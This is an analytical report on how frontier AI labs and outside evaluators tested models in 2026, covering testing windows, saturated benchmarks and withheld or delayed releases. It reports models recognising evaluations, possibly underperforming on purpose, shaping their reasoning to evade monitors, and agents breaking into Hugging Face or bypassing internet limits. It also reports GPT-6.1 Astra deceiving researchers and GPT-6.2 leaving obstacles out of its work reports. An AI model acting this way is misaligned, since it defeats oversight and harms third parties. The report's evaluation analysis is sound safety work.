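Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the old version the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reported that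 an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on what its competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
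| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table lists no commitment to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is probably when the pressure to shorten tests would be greatest. The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic's working definition limits to those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

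In an April 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But this doesn't promise a pause, so outsiders can't hold the company to one.

OpenAI's clause may change. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company has since asked for common safety standards, so that developers who take more precautions aren't at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its own pause in training that year, which it said had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI added that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

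## Claude Opus 4.6: how many days outside evaluators get

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, its *System Card* (2026) reported how long some outside evaluators had spent on the model, a detail companies often leave out. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it for misalignment over three working days, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week to test it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

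UK AISI and Apollo wrote or approved the descriptions of their own work, so these descriptions are firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts of GPT-4o and o3. The short testing windows also came at a bad time for Anthropic, because Opus 4.6 scored so high on many of the company's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show the model was safe.

### What the outside evaluators found

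UK AISI examined the narrow question of whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic's own staff were using it. It ran an early snapshot through simulated research tasks and compared it with two older models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

However, Opus 4.6 was better than the older models at recognising a test. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, versus about 11% for the older models. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and UK AISI gave this as one limit on its findings. UK AISI had also tried only a few sabotage scenarios.

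thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that three working days are only enough for limited automated tests. That is roughly what UK AISI did, but it still got useful comparisons with the older models. It later confirmed that its findings seemed representative of the final model, so the early snapshot is less of a worry here than it was with o3. The three days also cover only the misalignment work. Anthropic wrote that UK AISI and CAISI between them also looked at weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards, but it didn't give the time UK AISI spent on any of these.

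Apollo received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, which left at most eight weekdays to test the second before the launch. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often said it was being evaluated. UK AISI found such remarks rare, perhaps because the two organisations used different scenarios or checkpoints. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments and asked readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

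Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's own summary. Writing only that Apollo had tested the model and found no egregious misalignment would have been true but misleading.

CAISI had one week for biology and one week for cybersecurity, though Anthropic doesn't say whether these were the same week. For cybersecurity, CAISI gave the model hundreds of challenges and had it help specialists with real tasks, and they discovered several new vulnerabilities in open and closed source software. A week was therefore enough to show that Opus 4.6 could do something potentially dangerous, but it is harder to show that a model can't do something, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers set it up badly.

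### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

Many of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" tests, which use a fairly easy version of a dangerous task. If a model fails, the company can be confident that it would fail the real task. If it passes, the company needs other evidence to judge whether the model is dangerous.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force set a capability threshold for AI research: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests for this threshold. In one, it made a small language model train 34 times faster, well above the fourfold speedup needed to pass. On a set of self-contained research tasks, it scored 0.6124, just above the cutoff of 0.6. It failed a few tests, including one on writing a compiler for an unusual programming language. Anthropic concluded that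 most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and said it would probably drop them.

The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff instead. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and the others became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 of 16.

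Anthropic had good reason to follow up, because several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent. Some, for example, had doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who gave the reassuring answer, and some of them might have misread the question too. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. An outside evaluator could judge more independently, but three days is too short to test whether a model can manage a researcher's work for weeks at a time.

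The situation was similar in biology, where Anthropic's higher threshold concerns substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program. Opus 4.6 had largely saturated the automated tests for that threshold, meaning it scored too high for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied on human trials and expert red-teamers instead. In cybersecurity, where the policy had no formal threshold, the model had saturated all of the company's current tests.

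Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the thresholds for both biology and AI research, but called the case on AI research "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk and published it on February 10, five days after the launch. thezvi agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 but thought the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. In the first part of his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, he argued that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing procedures.

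As quick automated tests saturate and stop being useful, the company has to rely more on human trials, expert red-teaming and new experiments, which makes outside evaluators' time more important.

### Using the model to debug its own evaluations

Anthropic also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it. It warned that as models improve and schedules stay short, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

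Anthropic thought the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous goals. This reasoning is partly circular, since Anthropic looked for such goals partly through evaluations. But it also relied on reports from people using the model and on its view that its current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals.

An ordinary mistake seems more likely than sabotage. If the model introduces a bug that lowers its score, staff in a hurry may not notice, because they hope to see a low score on a dangerous task. AI assistance can also catch mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to compare results across its AI research tests and found grading failures and two subtasks in which Opus 4.6 had used prohibited solutions.

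Outside evaluators are a useful check here because they can use their own software. But they need time to get it working with a new model, and if they also rush and ask that model for help, their check is less independent.

### Access, active testing and the calendar gap

Saying that an evaluator "had a week" can refer to different periods. The access window is the time when the evaluator can use the model. Active testing is the part of that window the evaluator spends testing. The calendar gap runs from the day the evaluator first gets access until the public release, and may include days when it has no access or has already finished testing.

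For example, METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on September 3, 2024, nine days before OpenAI released it on September 12. METR ended its evaluations on September 9, so it had only six days to test the model.

Most figures in the table below come from a list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The entries for Opus 4.6 itself follow Anthropic's system card.

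| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access window | Active testing | Calendar gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | Began September 3 | Up to 6 days | 9 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly within one week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 16, 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated |
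| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Began July 10 | Three weeks | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Began September 22 | Less than a week | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Began November 4 | Two weeks | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated | 8 days, from November 13 | At least 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | Included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not stated |
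| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI (misalignment only) | Not stated | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Several days of probing in the cyber tests | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Began January 24 | Preliminary tests, length not stated | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | SecureBio (biology) | Not stated | 8 days, April 2–9 | At least 21 days |

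OpenAI wrote in its system card that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". They may have counted from different starting points or included different parts of the work. Either way, METR had longer than some other o3 testers, who reportedly got less than a week.

The figure for GPT-5.5 depends heavily on whether it counts the days from the start of testing to release or the days spent testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, began its assessment at least three weeks before the release but spent eight days on it. OpenAI might have used the remaining time to act on the findings, which would be a good reason to end outside testing early. It might also have changed the model after SecureBio finished.

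The table can't show whether testing windows are getting shorter across the industry. It covers different evaluators doing different work, and it ends in April 2026, before GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR's work for OpenAI got longer between o1-preview and GPT-5, but UK AISI's misalignment testing of Opus 4.6 was shorter than the eight days recorded for Opus 4.5.

### The windows nobody discloses

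miclchen included only models with a stated or approximate duration, and warned that many others had outside testing of undisclosed length. The list has eight OpenAI entries (some covering more than one model), four from Anthropic and only one from Google. In the Google entry, outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 for "a number of weeks".

Because some testing windows are undisclosed, the disclosed ones could be skewed in either direction. Long windows may be over-represented, because a company that gives evaluators a month has a reason to publicize it. But evaluators also have a reason to mention a short window, because it explains why their conclusions are tentative. Without the undisclosed windows, nobody can calculate a typical figure for the industry.

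Ranking companies by this table would also be unfair, because it would tend to penalise those that disclose their testing windows. Anthropic gets criticism for UK AISI's three days because it let the institute publish the number. Google gave no dates for UK AISI's testing of Gemini 2.5, so critics had no figure to criticise. Companies could easily fix this by listing the dates of access, the days of active testing and the checkpoint used for each evaluator.

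### The benchmark of 20 business days

miclchen quotes two documents from 2025 that suggest how long an outside evaluation should take. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems.

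The benchmark of 20 business days is four working weeks. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 weekdays before release, not counting the release day, though it is unclear whether METR kept its access until then. Its evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 weekdays, and no other period of active testing in the table comes closer to the benchmark. UK AISI's work on Opus 4.6 took 15% of the benchmark period.

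Neither document existed in 2024 or early 2025, so companies could hardly have followed them then. AEF-1's figure also applies only to substantially new systems, which may not include Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only 73 days earlier. The EU figure is harder to set aside because, in the passage miclchen quotes, it depends on the risk and the method, not on how new the model is.

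*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still usually get days rather than weeks, though access ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again. This can prevent false alarms and reveal dangerous abilities that a quick test would miss.

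Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may interfere with its release schedule. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce the burden by following standard terms and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. Even with both measures, longer evaluations still conflict with a fixed launch date unless the company gives evaluators the model earlier.

Time is also only one limit on an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues separate it from access to the model and information about it. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only send requests and read the answers, while "white-box" access lets them examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. Twenty days of black-box testing could reveal less about a hidden ability than five days with a version that evaluators can fine-tune, so the number of days alone doesn't measure the quality of a test.

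### Why more computers can't replace more days

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know how often Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, can break into a simulated company network. Each round takes two days. On the first day, the evaluator runs 200 attempts. On the second, its staff read the transcripts, work out why attempts failed, and improve the setup, a step called elicitation.

In the first round, Heron succeeds in 10 of the 200 attempts, or 5%. The transcripts show that the testing software cuts off long outputs, so some of the passwords Heron finds never reach it. The staff fix the fault, and in the second round Heron succeeds 20% of the time. They then notice that it doesn't keep track of which machines it has already tried, so they give it a file for notes. In the third round, it succeeds 35% of the time.

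An evaluator can complete one round in three days and ten rounds in 20 days. With three days, it could use the last day to rerun the attempts with the fixed software and find that 20% succeeded, but it would have no time to learn why the other 80% failed.

The evaluator with three days could try to compensate by running 2,000 attempts at once instead of 200, which would shrink the margin of error on its first result from about 3 percentage points to about 1. But that result would still measure Heron with broken software, and the evaluator would still have to read the transcripts before it could fix the fault.

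The numbers are invented, and real gains would be less regular. Evaluators usually learn less from later rounds than from earlier ones, and might learn nothing new after the fifth. But one of Anthropic's results shows how much the setup can matter. In a test of making computer code run faster, Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold with the standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of expert work, and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. By that estimate, changing the tools raised the result from about one day of expert work to more than a working week.

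AI can shorten each round of testing. In two open-ended audits of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 20 automated investigators in parallel, then had a model read their combined findings and suggest 20 new directions. It repeated this loop about 50 times. Human evaluators taking two days a round would have needed months.

But automated reading also has limits. To look for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher checked the ones it flagged. Anthropic warned, in a passage thezvi quotes, that subtle underperformance "could easily go undetected" by this kind of check. Faster rounds help most when the evaluator knows what to look for, but Apollo needed to develop new experiments.

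### Human uplift trials

An uplift trial tests whether a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing people who use it with people who don't, or who use an older model. It is slow because the testers have to recruit participants, give them days to work and have experts grade the results. Some recent safety reports, such as Meta's on Muse Spark, don't include one. Time pressure may be a reason, but a company could also leave one out because of the cost, because it considers an earlier trial sufficient, or because it doesn't want to publish the details.

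Anthropic ran uplift trials for Opus 4.6. These trials take longer than automated tests, so it ran them on an earlier snapshot without safeguards, then used automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. This is a sensible way to fit a slow test into a short schedule, but it works less well if the automated tests are saturated, because two models can both score near the top and still differ in ability.

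In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write plans for new biological work. Those with a model scored roughly twice as high as those with only the internet. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly. Experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

In another, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a warning. Its previous threshold of 4.5 was easier to trigger, but the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, which is above both.

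| Model used | Time to complete the task | Average critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Participants seem to have done slightly worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. But groups with more days made fewer mistakes, so the Opus 4.5 group's extra day could explain some or all of the difference, as Anthropic acknowledged. The trial is still evidence that Opus 4.6 was well short of the warning level after three days, but it isn't good evidence that the model was less helpful than Opus 4.5. Giving every group the same number of days would have made the comparison much more useful.

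### When a short window may be enough

A company can reasonably ask for less testing of a model that closely resembles one it has already tested. None of the 16 staff in Anthropic's survey thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. The automated audits found similar rates of misaligned behaviour. Charnock and colleagues accept that basic access may suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

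But similar models can still behave differently. UK AISI saw refusals of safety research fall by more than half between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and mentions of being evaluated fall by almost four-fifths. Small improvements also matter more when a model is close to a threshold, as Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was. And the argument depends on someone having tested the older model thoroughly, but UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. A series of short tests can't replace a long one unless evaluators build on their earlier work.

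With continuous access, evaluators could follow a model through training, prepare their experiments on early checkpoints and use the last few days to check the final version. A three-day window at the end would then be much less of a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

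This might have helped Apollo. Opus 4.5 had been public since November and, according to UK AISI's figures, also mentioned being evaluated. Apollo could therefore have started developing some of its experiments before it received Opus 4.6. To do this routinely, however, an evaluator needs money and staff between launches, and the developer has to trust it with unreleased models for months. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally pass on what they learn, though they think access controls and legal agreements can manage the risk.

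Anthropic also promises to keep testing its frontier models after release. Outside evaluators can then take as long as they need, and real use may reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. If evaluators find something serious in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. But they can't influence the decision to release, and anyone who wants to misuse the model has access while they test. Charnock and colleagues add that a public model's safeguards can hide its full ability, and that request limits can prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. A company that relies on later testing should therefore give evaluators special access after launch too.

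UK AISI tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research inside Anthropic. Public release is also too late to test for that risk, because Anthropic's staff were already using the model before launch to work on its evaluations. The useful deadline for this outside testing is the start of internal deployment.

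## Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra: releases withheld, suspended or delayed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back new models because of their own test results. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August and scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September. These cases are the best available test of whether safety findings can slow a launch, and in all three they did. But Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for weeks before outsiders could read about it, and OpenAI's most serious incident of that summer began in one of its own evaluations.

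### Mythos Preview: a long report and no general release

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't put the model on sale. Only partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software, could use it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the card was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

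Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi wrote that a general release would have given anyone with a credit card a supply of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. He was taking Anthropic's word for this, but he thought the public demonstrations and the cooperation of large technology firms made it credible.

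Anthropic restricted the model's release because of the cyber results, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. Another developer with the same results and the same policy could have released the model. No voluntary commitment required Anthropic to publish the card either, since the White House commitment covers only public releases.

Anthropic first let its staff use an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had held before internal use of a model. Staff had the model for at least 36 days before the card came out, and the reporting lag doesn't include those days.

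During those weeks, Anthropic came to use the model "quite broadly", according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, often with more freedom and less human involvement than it gave earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic gave the model more freedom because it was so reliable. That is sensible, but it also means that a rare failure can do more damage.

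Anthropic's policy does require its Risk Reports to cover a model used only by staff if, in Anthropic's own judgement, the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company published a Risk Report on February 24, the day staff got access to Mythos Preview, but the report apparently did not mention the model. Mythos Preview seems to meet the criterion, since Anthropic soon considered it too dangerous to sell. However, the company may not have known on the first day of internal use how capable the model was.

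thezvi thought the tests in the card would catch a dangerous model "up to a point". A severe problem would be hard to hide from so many different tests, but he argued that a model could pass them all with fairly simple strategies if it learned those strategies undetected during training. He was confident that Mythos Preview was as well-behaved as Anthropic believed, and becoming less so about future models.

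He also quotes an exchange about the wording of the card, a 244-page report on an unreleased model. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, accused Anthropic of training away warning signs and then calling the model its best aligned. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that the card had flagged the limits of its methods fairly well. But he said his early drafts were blunter about how inadequate those methods would be for a superhuman system, and that he would have pushed for different language if he had had more time.

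### Fable 5: one model in two configurations

In June 2026, Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of one new model, with one system card. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

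This lets the public use most of a powerful model without waiting for the cyber risk to go away. It also relies heavily on the safeguards, because a customer who gets past them has something close to Mythos 5. For a release like this, test results on safeguards matter as much as those on capability.

By June 13 Anthropic had revised the card to clarify that some concerns about the model's welfare applied to an earlier version of the safeguards. In a later correction, it admitted that the card had described a grading change for one benchmark that was not yet in place when it ran the published tests. Anthropic listed both revisions at the front of the card.

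The US government reportedly ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 after launch, and the model later returned to service. The dates and grounds of the order are unconfirmed, so the suspension is not evidence that a safety finding stopped a release. A government order would also be a different kind of check from the companies' own decisions on Mythos Preview and Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra: a warning before the launch

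OpenAI disclosed Astra's most serious risk almost four weeks before it released the model. On August 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained that a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

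OpenAI confirmed and explained the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

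The framework's rule on safeguards during development had a practical effect in this case. Before it had confirmed the rating, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new controls. The wider sequence of pauses and releases was as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation break into the systems of Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI says Astra may be at the Critical level and pauses some internal work |
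| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating |
| September 3 | Astra's rollout begins, and OpenAI publishes the system card |
| By September 25 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| September 28 | UK AISI publishes a post on Astra; the press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
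| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). It covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI said it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and attack them in tests.

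OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it didn't publish the original launch date, so outsiders can't work out how many days the safety work added. Even with the delay, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had only three days with Astra, and it again asked readers not to conclude much from its results.

OpenAI also limited the launch. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access on September 3 and other paying customers would follow, while people on the free tier and the cheapest plan got none. Only a group of testers initially got the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI made the product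 worse to reduce risk, which is stronger evidence of caution than a statement of concern.

### What OpenAI published on launch day

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, so the reporting lag was zero. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on many measures of behaviour. The table also includes refusal rates that OpenAI had published two days earlier.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
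|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Mentioned being tested in the same coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Shaped its written reasoning as instructed | 16.1% | 60.9% |

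Astra did better on the first four rows and worse on the last two. The last row covers a test in which OpenAI told the models to reason in a particular way, for instance by alternating capital and small letters or by writing about something unrelated. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI runs monitors that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to keep those signs out. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors.

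OpenAI reported this decline plainly, including in the short *Safety overview* (2026) it published the same day. It decided to launch anyway because Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. But that conclusion relies on tests, which are weaker evidence when the model recognises more of them and reveals less in its reasoning. OpenAI partly checked for this problem by removing the coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

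On September 9 OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It recorded the addition in the card's change log. Customers who read the card in its first six days saw a less cautious version.

### UK AISI's findings and the 25 days

UK AISI published a post on Astra on September 28, 25 days after the rollout began. OpenAI had already included the post's main finding in the launch card.

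The institute had built a simulation of a difficult hacking test in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident, to see whether Astra would go outside the test and attack makers of open-source software without being asked. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra had no access to real systems in any of the runs.

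A customer who read that passage on September 3 could learn that Astra needs explicit boundaries, but the card did not include a comparison with earlier models. UK AISI did not say publicly until September 28 that Astra behaved this way more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear why 29.2% is so much higher than the 12% in the card, though the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

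The comparison matters because OpenAI's safety overview presents Astra as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". For 25 days, customers had OpenAI's evidence that Astra improved on Sol and no published figure suggesting otherwise. The overview also omits UK AISI's finding, which customers could learn of only by reading well into a card that is tens of thousands of words long.

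Part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Astra also often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the result is weaker evidence about real use. However, UK AISI noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated during earlier incidents. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card, which may account for some of the 25 days.

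### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. These faults affected its main selling point, since OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

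OpenAI gave the public little detail. It said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by this. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the choice to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

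One weakness of tying reports to releases is that a company that drops a model completely no longer has the usual reason to publish a report, although the results might be especially useful to other developers trying to avoid the same faults. Anthropic chose to publish a 244-page report on Mythos Preview even though it withheld the model.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 therefore delayed OpenAI by some weeks but did not end the Astra line.

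It is difficult to tell whether OpenAI fixed the faults. In the new system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI writes that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well report better than GPT-6.1 but worse than GPT-6, and OpenAI's highlights compare it only with GPT-6. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also compares the new Astra's performance with that of GPT-6 Astra, but it compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which did reach customers.

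GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In the September card, OpenAI had promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It did not say where the limit was, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 came close to it.

### The risk that comes before release

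OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The clearest example is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products had at the time. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the public safeguards would have prevented it.

That difference is reasonable, because thorough elicitation means removing the safeguards. The containment around the test then has to prevent the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, and in July it failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

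Outside evaluators face the same problem. UK AISI reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in 10 of them. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, all between July 25 and 28. Most were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the count makes the behaviour look more common than it was. UK AISI has since changed its security and reported the changes on October 1.

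Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to other incidents from that summer. The pause went much further than delaying a product launch because OpenAI had decided that its own development work was dangerous.

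A model that helps build its successors could do subtler harm. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI describes how a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no damage for months. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and called it the first model at that level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

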